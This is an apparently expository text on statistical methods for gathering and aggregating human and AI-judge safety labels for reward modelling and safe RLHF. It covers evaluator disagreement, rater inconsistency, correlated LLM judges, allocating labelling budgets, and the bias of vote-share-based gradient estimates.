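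Demographics are only a rough guide to how someone will judge safety. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that individual rating behaviour and moral values predict safety labels better than demographic groups do, but cost more to collect. Its own analysis found that culture matters even in general safety datasets not designed to bring out cultural differences. The influence of evaluators' backgrounds also depends on the content. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes an earlier study in which evaluators' backgrounds and beliefs correlated with whether they flagged anti-Black posts, but less so with how they judged vulgar ones. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), demographic groups differed over whether a model should redirect a user gently, refuse outright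 or give practical advice in high-stakes situations. The paper warns against treating such differences as caused by identity or using them to predict what an individual will think.

Majority voting can remove a minority's objection completely. Suppose 30% of the population consistently judges a certain kind of response unsafe and the other 70% judges it safe. If a team draws evaluators at random and keeps only the majority label, that label will be "unsafe" less often as the panel grows.

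| Evaluators (M) | Chance that the majority label is "unsafe" | Standard error of the vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 22% | 0.26 |
| 5 | 16% | 0.20 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.15 |
| 25 | 1.7% | 0.09 |
| 101 | under 0.01% | 0.05 |

With one evaluator per query, about 30% of the labels for this kind of response would still be "unsafe", and a reward model could learn from them. A majority vote of 101 evaluators would almost never produce that label, but it would give the most accurate estimate of the minority's size if the team keeps the vote share as well as the winning label.

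Even an exact vote share doesn't show whether the 30% who vote "unsafe" are always the same people, and a team can find out only by recording who cast each vote. Suppose each evaluator judges ten responses of this kind. If a consistent minority objects to them, 30% of evaluators will vote "unsafe" on all ten, compared with about six in a million if each person votes "unsafe" at random 30% of the time.

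### Inconsistent answers and personal rating scales

Asking the same person twice can also help separate unstable answers from settled views. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many answers in preference datasets don't reflect a genuine preference. They searched two datasets, PluriHarms and PRISM, for people who had rated the same or very similar items more than once. PRISM contains conversations with AI models, rated by about 1,500 people. Of the 683 pairs of repeated ratings in PRISM, 136 differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

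The team classified 44 PRISM cases in which a person rated identical content inconsistently. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, where someone answers without having an opinion, and 14 to preferences constructed on the spot, which depend on whatever comes to mind. Four looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a genuine preference that had not yet settled. These categories are the team's interpretation, based largely on the content. In PluriHarms, three pairs of prompts had the same meaning in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One evaluator rated a request for instructions on sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

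This inconsistency is correlated with how harmful evaluators rate prompts, so it won't simply cancel out as M increases, as pure noise would. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms evaluators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent evaluators, the majority's harm verdict flipped on 18.6% of prompts. The makeup of the data may enlarge these effects, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and borderline prompts, which PluriHarms favours, flip more easily than ordinary ones. As the researchers acknowledge, it is still unknown whether removing these evaluators would produce a better reward model.

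Some people are consistent but simply use the scale differently. One evaluator's 60 may mean the same as another's 80. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this with a method called per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. It starts from one reward model for everyone and fits a straight line for each evaluator j:

$$\text{rating}_j=\alpha_j\times\text{reward score}+\beta_j$$

The offset β captures how high or low the person's ratings are in general, and the slope α captures how far they spread them out. A line based on a few ratings is unreliable, so PEBS moves each person's values part of the way towards the population average. The weight on the person's own value is

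$$\omega_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}$$

where τ² is the true variance between people and V_j is the error variance of this person's estimate. Suppose offsets vary between people with variance 100, and a single rating has an error variance of 400. After four ratings, V is 100 and PEBS gives half the weight to the person's own offset. After 16 ratings, V is 25 and the weight rises to 0.8.

Raj tested the method by predicting held-out ratings from 1,394 PRISM participants. On the 100-point scale, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 25.52 points with one line for everyone, 23.73 with a separate line for each person and 23.33 with PEBS, 8.58% lower than with the shared line. On PluriHarms, the reduction was 9.66%. Correcting only each person's offset on PRISM reduced the error by 7.46%, so most of the gain there came from accounting for how high or low each person tends to rate.

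PEBS does not improve pairwise judgments, because a line with a positive slope keeps outputs in the same order. The share of pairs ranked correctly was 68.34% with and without PEBS. It could matter more for absolute judgments, because changing the offset can move an output across the safety threshold. The method needs at least five ratings per person, and with about three it did worse than the shared line. It increased the error for 28.1% of evaluators. People with few ratings and unusual views are especially at risk, because PEBS moves their lines furthest towards the average. The results also did not carry over to every reward model. In a test on HelpSteer2, predictions became much worse with two of the four. PEBS predicts how each person will rate an output, but its predictions don't show whether a strict evaluator is overcautious or has noticed a harm that others missed.

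### Averaging disagreement out or keeping it

Developers who average votes usually assume that each output has a stable quality, which evaluators perceive with some error. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this works when one response is clearly better, but they argue that different kinds of inconsistency need different remedies. A team should discard an answer with no opinion behind it, but fix the question when the answer depends on the wording. They consider the objections that existing training methods already work well, that inconsistencies cancel out at scale, and that models with separate parameters for each evaluator can absorb what remains. They reply that adding noise parameters does not tell these kinds of inconsistency apart, and that standard noise models handle errors that lean in one direction especially badly.

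Li and colleagues argue that evaluators' disagreement should be kept, because averaging hides legitimate differences in the borderline cases where safety systems are most likely to fail. They found that safety models adapted to individual evaluators were significantly better at predicting those people's harm ratings. But a system that preserves every difference will also preserve careless answers and treat them as reflecting the evaluators' values.

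Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that when two evaluators have different reward functions, no algorithm can always recover their average reward from pooled comparisons that don't record who cast each vote, even with unlimited votes. For example, suppose 60% of all votes favour response A over response B. If both evaluators choose A 60% of the time, the average score difference between the responses is 0.41 under the Bradley-Terry model. If one chooses A 99.9% of the time and the other 20.1%, the vote share is the same but the average score difference is 2.76. Recording who cast each vote and having each evaluator repeat the comparison many times would make the two cases easy to distinguish, but few projects could afford to do that for every query.

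Averaging votes makes sense when evaluators disagree about facts or instructions, once the team has dealt with shared errors. There is a much stronger case for keeping votes separate when the same people consistently object to the same kind of output, and a developer could give such a group its own safety constraint. To help decide which situation it is in, a team could repeat a small sample of queries and record who answered them.

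### AI judges as extra evaluators

Language models can judge outputs much more cheaply than people, but a panel of several models may provide few independent votes because their errors can be correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

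The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and a predicted 94% if the judges had erred independently. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the votes, was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority. The judges' errors were similarly correlated on RewardBench, where judges choose between two responses, and the panel counted as 1.99 independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 on the sentence tasks. However, he simulated the human panels by drawing labels at random from the pool, so the estimate leaves out any errors that real colleagues would share because of their background or working conditions.

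*RoPoLL* (2026) reports higher correlations among 13 judges, averaging 0.49 on two Nvidia datasets and 0.71 on UltraFeedback, whose reference labels come from GPT-4. The corresponding limits are about 2.0 and 1.4 independent judges. These correlations are between the judges' scores, so they probably overstate how much error the judges share. Two good judges will give similar scores because both recognise quality.

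Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured errors directly and included newer models and safety data. Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five small open-weight models two kinds of prompt. The panel was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges on RewardBench and 2.9 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The table compares several panels on the same 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF.

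| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 5 | 0.29 | 2.32 | 65% | 69.0% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 0.32 | 1.82 | 65% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.37 | 71% | 68.0% |
| All six frontier models plus the five small ones | 11 | 0.25 | 3.11 | 67% | 71.3% |

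GPT, Claude and Grok come from three different companies, but their errors are the most strongly correlated in the table. Their majority vote was less accurate than the average of the three judges. On RewardBench, the same three models were individually about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.56.

Mistakes in the reference labels could explain part of this. If 8% of the labels were wrong, three perfect judges would each appear to be 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would coincide every time. When Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels for their main panel, the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But the small models in that panel make so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels have little effect, so this test is weak evidence about the frontier models.

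Combining strong and weak judges reduced the correlation between their errors. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to the six frontier ones, the effective number of judges on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 1.96 to 3.11, and the majority's accuracy rose from 67.3% to 71.3%. On RewardBench, the mixed panel had an effective number of 3.83, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The weaker judges made many more errors than the frontier models, though those errors were less correlated with the frontier models' own.

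## More evaluators or more queries under a fixed budget

With a fixed number of votes, asking three evaluators about each query makes the labels more accurate but covers only a third as many queries. OpenAI's summarisation project usually collected one vote per comparison for this reason. The better choice depends on what the votes are for, how noisy they are and how much a new query costs.

### Estimating an average over queries

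The simplest use of votes is to estimate an average, such as how often evaluators would call a policy's responses unsafe. Let p_i be the share of all potential evaluators who would call response i unsafe. These shares differ between responses, with variance σ²_between. Individual votes on response i also vary around p_i, with variance p_i(1 − p_i), and σ²_within is the average of that quantity over all responses. If M independent evaluators judge a randomly chosen response, the vote share they produce has variance σ²_between + σ²_within/M. Averaging over N responses divides this by N:

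$$\operatorname{Var}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{NM}$$

Adding evaluators to each query shrinks only the within-query part of the variance, while adding queries shrinks both parts. If new queries are free and the budget covers T votes, N is T/M and the variance becomes (Mσ²_between + σ²_within)/T. This rises with M, so one vote per query gives the lowest variance. Suppose σ²_within is 2.25 times σ²_between and the team has 30,000 votes. Compared with one vote per query, three votes per query make the variance 62% higher, and 300 votes on each of 100 queries make it 93 times as high.

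In practice, someone has to write or collect the prompts, and the policy has to generate the responses. If each query costs c_q before anyone judges it and each vote costs c_v, a budget B pays for N = B/(c_q + Mc_v) queries. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$\operatorname{Var}=\frac{(c_q+Mc_v)\left(\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}/M\right)}{B}$$

When we multiply out the brackets, only two terms depend on M. One is Mc_vσ²_between, which grows with M, and the other is c_qσ²_within/M, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best evaluator count is

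$$M^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_q}{c_v}\times\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}}$$

If a query costs four times as much as a vote and the variance ratio is again 2.25, M* is √(4 × 2.25), or 3. The table shows what a budget worth 6,300 votes would buy in this case.

| Evaluators per query (M) | Queries (N) | Total votes | Variance relative to M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,260 | 1,260 | 1.33 |
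| 2 | 1,050 | 2,100 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 900 | 2,700 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 700 | 3,500 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 450 | 4,500 | 1.40 |

Any number of evaluators per query from two to five gives a variance within 7% of the minimum, so a team needs only rough estimates of its costs and variances.

One can estimate the variance ratio from agreement rates. Two independent evaluators disagree about response i with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i), so σ²_within is half the average disagreement rate. The BeaverTails evaluators disagreed on 18.3% of safe-or-unsafe labels, so σ²_within is about 0.09. If half of all votes are "unsafe", the total variance of a single vote is 0.25, which leaves 0.16 for σ²_between. With the same cost ratio of 4, M* is 1.5. For harmlessness comparisons, where disagreement was 39.1%, the same calculation gives an M* of 3.8. If evaluators share errors, M* is lower, because adding evaluators to a query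 doesn't reduce their shared error, which therefore counts towards σ²_between.

### How a reward model learns from single votes

One vote per pair seems far too little to train a reward model. Sun and colleagues compare reward modelling with a public leaderboard where people had compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times. Each model had been in over 26,000 comparisons on average, enough to estimate a separate score for each. In reward modelling, each response usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 votes. Estimating N unrelated scores from random comparisons would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

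The reward model avoids this problem because it calculates scores from features of the text. Suppose it computes the same features for 1,000 different pairs because, in every pair, response A politely refuses a dangerous request and response B gives partial instructions. The model must then predict the same probability of a vote for A in every pair. As with a soft label, the loss is lowest when this probability equals the share of votes for A. If 73% of people would choose the refusal in each pair, 1,000 single votes estimate that share with a standard error of 0.014, the same as 1,000 votes on one pair. About 270 of the labels will favour B, but the model can still learn the right probability without anyone correcting them.

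New pairs also teach the model about features that the old ones don't contain. In a linear reward model, the score is a weighted sum of features. If x_i is the difference between the features of the two responses in pair i, one vote on that pair adds

$$p_i(1-p_i)\,x_ix_i^{\top}$$

to the statistical information about the weights. Further votes on the same pair add information only in the direction of x_i. With 300 votes on each of 100 pairs, a team could pin down at most 100 independent combinations of weights, however accurate the vote shares. A model with 4,000 features would have at least 3,900 combinations about which the votes provide no information.

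Sun and colleagues prove that neural networks can learn this way too. As the number of single-vote comparisons grows, the fitted network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones, and its scores approach the true scores up to a constant. The proof assumes that true scores vary smoothly with the features and that training finds a nearly optimal fit. The error bound shrinks much more slowly when there are more features. With the thousands of features that language models produce, it barely shrinks as data accumulates, so a developer can't use it to work out how many comparisons are enough.

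### When single votes fall short

If evaluators are barely better than chance, repeated votes may be worth more than new queries. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) describes a 2008 study in which Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis trained decision trees on noisy labels. When the labels were very noisy, some of these learners did better with many labels per example than with single labels on more examples. The cost of obtaining new examples also mattered, as in the formula for M*. *Quantity vs Quality* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2022) found a similar pattern after adding controlled amounts of label noise to a database of handwritten digits. As noise increased, relabelling old examples became more valuable relative to collecting new ones.

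Khetan and colleagues calculated how accurate workers need to be for single labels to be the better choice. Their analysis covers two-class problems and the training method described earlier, which estimates workers' skill by comparing their labels with the model's predictions. For a fixed total number of labels, the bound on the classifier's excess error is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{M}}{1-2\beta_M}$$

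The numerator grows with M because the budget covers fewer examples. β_M measures the uncertainty that remains about each true label, and it falls as M grows. When all workers are equally accurate, M = 1 gives the lowest bound if their accuracy is at least 82.5%. By the earlier estimates, InstructGPT's screened contractors (84%) and the BeaverTails safe-or-unsafe labels (90%) meet this threshold, but the BeaverTails harmlessness comparisons (73%) do not. However, the threshold is conservative because it comes from comparing upper bounds on the error. In the team's experiments, single labels were best at much lower accuracies.

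Collecting one vote per query also becomes less useful when a team runs out of distinct queries. If a company can buy 5,000 votes but has only 500 transcripts of successful attacks on its model, the best remaining use of the money is to collect more votes on each transcript. It could generate variations of the attacks, but near-copies have almost the same features and add little coverage.

Training on single votes can also distort a reward model whose assumptions are wrong. Suppose evaluators choose the wrong response by accident 10% of the time, even when the better one is obvious. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't account for such slips, so it fits the 90/10 split with a score difference of 2.2, however large the true difference is. Because the same network produces all the scores, compressing the differences for obvious pairs can distort other scores. Taking the majority of three votes would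 reduce the error rate on obvious pairs to 2.8% and allow a difference of 3.5. Dorner and Hardt cite a study which found that fitting all the separate labels by maximum likelihood beats majority voting when the model's assumptions are right but can perform poorly when they are wrong. Majority voting was more robust, but it requires more than one vote per query.

Pooling also requires training to stop before the network memorises its labels, which a large network can do. A network that has memorised them will reproduce an evaluator's mistake instead of averaging it with correct votes on similar pairs.

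### Labelling experiments with a fixed budget

In one experiment, Khetan and colleagues (2017) tested their method on 100 simulated workers labelling CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. On average, one worker in five was always right and the other four guessed at random, so a label had only a 28% chance of being correct. With the total number of labels fixed, their method made the fewest errors with one label per image. The older Dawid-Skene approach, which needs overlapping labels, improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five.

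They found the same advantage for single labels on ImageNet, a much larger collection, using 1.2 million simulated labels and one to nine labels per image. They also tested labels from real workers, using the original crowdsourced annotations of objects in MS-COCO photographs. With a budget of 35,000 annotations and one to seven per image, single annotations were again best. New images were free in all of these tests, which favours single labels.

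In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) compared collecting one vote on each of 12,000 examples with collecting three votes on each of 4,000. They used real annotations for four language tasks: detecting offensive statements, judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying sentiment and finding answers in news articles. They trained three models, ranging from a simple bag-of-words classifier to a network with 750 million parameters. The bag-of-words classifier couldn't do the question-answering task. The scores below are averages over the models.

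| Task | 12,000 examples, one vote each | 4,000 examples, majority of three | 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them rechecked | 12,000 examples, reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Sentence inference | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 | 30.1 |

Collecting one vote per example beat taking the majority of three votes on fewer examples in all 11 combinations of task and model. The individual differences are small, and on question answering the gap of 1.7 points is well below the 4.5-point standard deviation between training runs. But such a consistent pattern would be unlikely if the two designs were equally good. Replacing the single votes with reference labels on all 12,000 examples, which cost more than the budget allowed, gained only 0.5 to 1.5 points, so even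 perfect labels could not have been worth giving up many examples. Better labels could help more on noisier safety comparisons.

The "rechecked" column comes from an adaptive design. Chen and colleagues trained a model on single votes, then collected two more votes on each of the 1,000 examples it fit worst. This design slightly outperformed single votes on every task. The advantage disappeared when they chose the examples at random instead, so the benefit came from putting the extra votes where mistakes were likely.

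Sun and colleagues (2024) varied the quality and quantity of preference comparisons in separate experiments. They took prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets and generated responses with six language models. An existing reward model supplied the "true" scores, and simulated annotators chose the better response more often when the gap between the two scores was large. The researchers trained new reward models on these choices, used the models to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and measured the improvement in true score.

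In the quality experiment, each reward model learned from 40,000 comparisons, of which between 5% and 38% were wrong. Bradley-Terry models did best when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As errors increased, their performance fell more than that of a simpler classifier, which looks at each response separately and predicts whether it won its comparison. In the quantity experiment, which used between 5,000 and 40,000 comparisons, the classifiers improved more consistently with more data than the Bradley-Terry models did. A team that relies on noisy single votes might therefore gain from changing the training method as well as buying more votes. The experiments don't show whether three votes on a third of the pairs would have been better, because the researchers did not vary the number of votes per pair.

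The same work suggests that choosing pairs with larger gaps in quality can improve accuracy as much as adding evaluators. In an example with normally distributed scores, single votes are right 67.5% of the time. Doubling both the spread of the scores and the typical gap between responses raises this to 77.8%, whereas a majority vote of three evaluators on the original pairs would reach at most 75%. Sun and colleagues widened the gaps by comparing responses to different prompts, which produced better reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were very similar. Real people may find comparisons across prompts harder than simulated annotators do, for example when judging a good recipe against a mediocre poem.

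### Comparing systems

Developers also use votes to test finished systems, for example to decide which of two safety classifiers is more accurate. Benchmark designers commonly collect several labels per test item and take the majority. Dorner and Hardt prove that collecting one label each for more items is a better way to find the more accurate of two binary classifiers, provided that the budget is large enough and each label is more likely to be right than wrong.

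To see why, give each test item +1 if only the better classifier matches the label, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 if the classifiers agree. If labels have accuracy q and the classifiers' true accuracies differ by ε, the average score is (2q − 1)ε. Taking a majority of three multiplies this average by

$$1+2q(1-q)$$

which is never more than 1.5, and is 1.39 at q = 0.73. Collecting three times as many items reduces random error by a factor of √3, or 1.73, so the extra items are worth more. This argument is only approximate, and the full proof uses more precise bounds on the chance of picking the wrong classifier. Dorner and Hardt also checked more than four billion combinations of settings numerically and found no exception for smaller budgets. The result can fail if unlabelled items are expensive, if labelling errors systematically favour the worse classifier, or if majority voting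 improves labels mainly on items where the better classifier is right.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, made the same recommendation for rating written text. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations of 181 English documents, into German by 15 systems and into Chinese by 13. Three translators rated every translation, so the researchers could simulate smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings. They measured how often a repeated study would agree with every significant difference between systems in the original. Studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per translation and half as many documents.

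The translators often disagreed about individual documents. For Chinese, the rank correlation between two translators' orderings of the systems was 0.29 on a single document but 0.85 over all the documents they shared. Much of the disagreement therefore averaged out without repeated ratings.

For German, stability also roughly doubled when the same person rated every system's translation of a given document, compared with assigning translations freely. A harsh rater then lowers all the systems' scores together, so the ranking is unaffected. Riley and colleagues caution that they used expert raters and studied only rankings, and that noisier settings may favour more ratings per item. They mention earlier research with non-expert raters, which concluded that scoring individual passages reliably takes at least 15 ratings each. A single passage needs many ratings because its rating errors can't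 average out across other passages.

### Measuring how people disagree

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, also studied comparisons between models, but often found that more than ten raters per item worked best. They fitted a statistical model to five sets of human labels, including the DICES safety ratings and toxicity ratings of 107,620 social media comments. They used it to generate artificial test sets with 100 to 50,000 ratings in total and one to 500 per item. They also simulated two AI models, one whose answers came from the same distribution as people's and one whose answers deviated from it by a controlled amount, and calculated how reliably a significance test could tell the two apart.

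On every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough with at least one way of scoring the models, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. The best number of ratings per item depended on the score. Scores that compare the full distribution of answers benefited more from extra raters than accuracy did, which compares only the most common answers. The simulation also gave each AI model as many answers per item as there were human raters, so adding raters made the measurements of both the models and the people more precise. This may have made large panels look more useful than they would be for a model that gives one fixed answer.

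A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), reports that more raters are needed when simulations account for each person's behaviour across items. With one error measure, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data. A lenient rater is lenient on many items, so if the same five people judge everything, adding items cannot average out their leniency. Recruiting more people helps, even if each item still gets only one vote. When raters judge both systems on the same items, as Riley and colleagues recommend, much of the leniency cancels out.

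Some scores are misleading when each item has only one vote. Suppose 60% of people would call a response unsafe. Model A correctly predicts 60%, and model B predicts 90%. We can measure each model's error as the distance between its prediction and the observed share of unsafe votes, which is either 0 or 1 with one evaluator.

| Votes per item | Average distance, A | Average distance, B | Average squared distance, A | Average squared distance, B |
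|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 |

With one vote per item, plain distance favours the overconfident model B, and adding similar items would only make the wrong result look more certain. Squared distance favours A with any number of votes, because the randomness of the votes adds the same amount to both models' errors. A team can therefore test predicted probabilities with single votes if it chooses the right score. But to find out whether a particular response divides people, it needs repeated votes on that response. The number of votes needed depends on the purpose. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites evidence that the point at which models trained on vote shares stop benefiting from extra votes can differ depending on whether the goal is to match the distribution of human answers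 or to rank items by uncertainty.

Like squared distance, the loss used to train reward models has its lowest average over single votes when the model predicts the true vote share, so errors on different queries can cancel. They don't cancel for a method that first converts each query's votes into a score difference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that difference is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the vote share. With a single vote, the estimated p is 0 or 1, which makes the score difference infinite. Such methods need many evaluators per query, even when new queries are free.

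## Turning a share of votes into a training signal

Some training methods skip the reward model and calculate the difference in return between two outputs directly from the votes on that pair. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) introduced one such method, ZPG, which Liu and colleagues later adapted to training with a safety constraint. ZPG is a zeroth-order method, which means it determines how to improve a policy by comparing it with slightly altered copies.

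### From votes to a policy update

A policy has d adjustable parameters, which we can write as a list θ. The gradient is the change in θ that raises the expected return fastest. ZPG estimates it as follows:

1. Pick a random direction v of length 1 and create a second policy with parameters θ + μv, where μ is a small distance.
2. Sample one trajectory from each policy, and repeat this until there are N pairs.
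3. For each pair, ask M evaluators which trajectory is better, and record the share who choose the one from the altered policy.
4. If a vote share is so close to 0 or 1 that it implies an impossibly large difference in returns, clip it to the nearest share that is possible.
5. Apply the inverse of the link function to each vote share, which turns it into an estimated difference in returns.
6. Average these estimates over the N pairs, multiply by d/μ and by v, and move θ a small step in the resulting direction.

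In symbols, the estimated gradient is

$$\hat g=\frac{d}{\mu}\left[\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sigma^{-1}(\hat p_n)\right]v$$

θ moves towards the altered policy if it seems better on average, and away from it otherwise. Dividing by μ turns a difference between two policies into a slope. Multiplying by d compensates for using a random direction, which captures, on average, only 1/d of the gradient.

With the logistic link, a three-to-one vote gives an estimated difference in return of ln 3, or 1.10, and a two-two split gives zero. A unanimous vote would give an infinite estimate, so Step 4 clips the estimates to the largest difference possible between two returns. If the discount factor is 0.85, for example, every return lies between 0 and 1/(1 − 0.85) = 6.67, so no estimated difference can exceed 6.67 in either direction after clipping.

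Liu and colleagues use the same calculation for absolute judgments. They estimate how far a trajectory's safety return is above or below the threshold by applying the inverse link to the share of evaluators who call the trajectory safe.

### Why more pairs do not remove the bias

Suppose four evaluators judge each pair, and every pair has a true difference of 1, so each evaluator picks the better trajectory with probability 0.731.

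| Votes for the better trajectory | Probability | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.6% | 6.67 |
| 3 | 42.0% | 1.10 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 0 |
| 1 | 5.7% | −1.10 |
| 0 | 0.5% | −6.67 |

The average of the estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 2.27, more than twice the true difference. The vote share is correct on average, but the estimate is too high because the inverse link gets steeper towards the ends. Going from three votes for the better trajectory to four raises the estimate by 5.57, while going from three to two lowers it by only 1.10.

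Averaging over more pairs makes the result more precise without making it more accurate. The standard error of the average is 0.09 with 1,000 pairs and 0.009 with 100,000, but the average stays close to 2.27 in both cases. More evaluators per pair do help. The expected estimate falls to 1.11 with 16 evaluators and 1.02 with 64. Once M is large enough that evaluators rarely vote unanimously, the bias for a true difference x is approximately

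$$\frac{\sinh x}{M}=\frac{e^{x}-e^{-x}}{2M}$$

Getting the bias below 0.01 takes about 120 evaluators when the true difference is 1, and a little over 1,000 when it is 3. These numbers apply when evaluators are independent. The bias comes from the variance of the vote share, so if evaluators share errors, adding more stops reducing the bias once the effective number of evaluators levels off.

Small differences are inflated by a larger factor than large ones, which does more harm than a constant factor, since that would only make the training steps longer. With four evaluators, a true difference of 1 becomes 2.27, while a difference of 5 becomes 6.52, because clipping leaves the estimate little room to exceed 5. This uneven inflation can hide rare, serious failures. Suppose that four in five of a policy's conversations are one point above the safety threshold and the fifth is five points below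 it. The true average is 0.2 points below the threshold, so the policy breaks the constraint. But the estimate from four evaluators per conversation averages 0.51 points above the threshold, and judging more conversations would only make this wrong estimate look more certain. With 16 evaluators, the estimate is 0.36 points below the threshold, which overstates the violation but places the policy on the correct side.

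A standard correction adds half a vote to each side before taking the logarithm. With four evaluators, this turns a true difference of 1 into an average estimate of 0.92, much closer than 2.27. But a unanimous vote now gives only ln(4.5/0.5), or 2.20, so the method badly underestimates large differences. In the example above, the policy would still appear safe, by 0.31 points.

No other correction can remove the bias completely. Whatever number we assign to each possible vote count, the expected estimate is a polynomial in p of degree at most M, but the inverse of the logistic link, ln(p/(1 − p)), is not a polynomial. The size of the bias therefore depends on the link function. If the probability of preferring an output rose linearly with the difference in returns, the inverse would also be linear, and averaging single votes over many pairs would give the right answer.

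### Two bounds on the error

Proofs that these methods work need a limit on the error for any pair, whatever its true difference. Liu and colleagues use a bound that Zhang and Ying had already proved in a slightly different setting:

$$\mathbb E\,|\text{error}|\;\le\;L\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{M}}+\frac{2G}{M^2}$$

G is the largest possible return, and L is the steepest slope of the inverse link within the clipping range. The first term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average of independent votes strays far from its expected value. Here, the vote share is within √(2 ln M/M) of the true probability, except with a chance of at most 1/M². The inverse link magnifies an error in the vote share by at most L. When the vote share is further off, the estimate and the true difference still both lie between −G and G, so they differ by at most 2G. Multiplying 2G by 1/M² gives the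 second term. Clipping never increases the error, because the true probability is always inside the clipping range.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, obtain a different bound as part of a method for keeping policies safe throughout training. They replace clipping with a tangent extension. Beyond each end of the possible range, the inverse link continues as a straight line with the slope it had at that end. The resulting curve has no sudden change of slope, so they can split the error into two parts. The first is the slope at the true probability multiplied by the error in the vote share, which averages to zero. The second comes from the curvature and is at most L₂/2 times the squared error in the vote share, where L₂ is the largest second derivative of the inverse link. The variance of a vote share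 is at most 1/(4M), so

$$|\text{bias}|\;\le\;\frac{L_2}{2}\times\frac{1}{4M}=\frac{L_2}{8M}$$

The rest of the error is random noise, which shrinks as the method averages over more queries. Zhang and Ying's bound limits the average size of the error, so it includes the noise as well as the bias, even though the noise would cancel out over many pairs. This is one reason the bound falls only as 1/√M.

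Chen and colleagues' bound therefore improves faster as M grows, but their estimates aren't necessarily more accurate for small panels. The tangent at the upper end is very steep, so a unanimous vote now gives 7.67 instead of 6.67. The table continues the example in which the true difference is 1 and returns go up to 6.67.

| Evaluators (M) | Expected estimate with clipping | Expected estimate with tangent extension | Bound on the error with clipping | Bound on the bias with tangent extension |
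|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.269 | 2.549 | 657 | 19,344 |
| 16 | 1.112 | 1.119 | 464 | 4,836 |
| 64 | 1.019 | 1.019 | 284 | 1,209 |
| 256 | 1.005 | 1.005 | 164 | 302 |

With four evaluators, the tangent extension makes the bias worse. With 64 or more, the two methods are almost identical here, and the bias falls roughly in proportion to 1/M for both. Clipping does more harm when the true difference is close to the largest possible one, because it cuts off overestimates but leaves underestimates.

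Both bounds are far larger than the actual errors because they use the worst values of L and L₂ anywhere in the range. For the logistic link, the inverse has slope 1/(p(1 − p)), which is steepest at the ends:

$$L=e^{G}+2+e^{-G}$$

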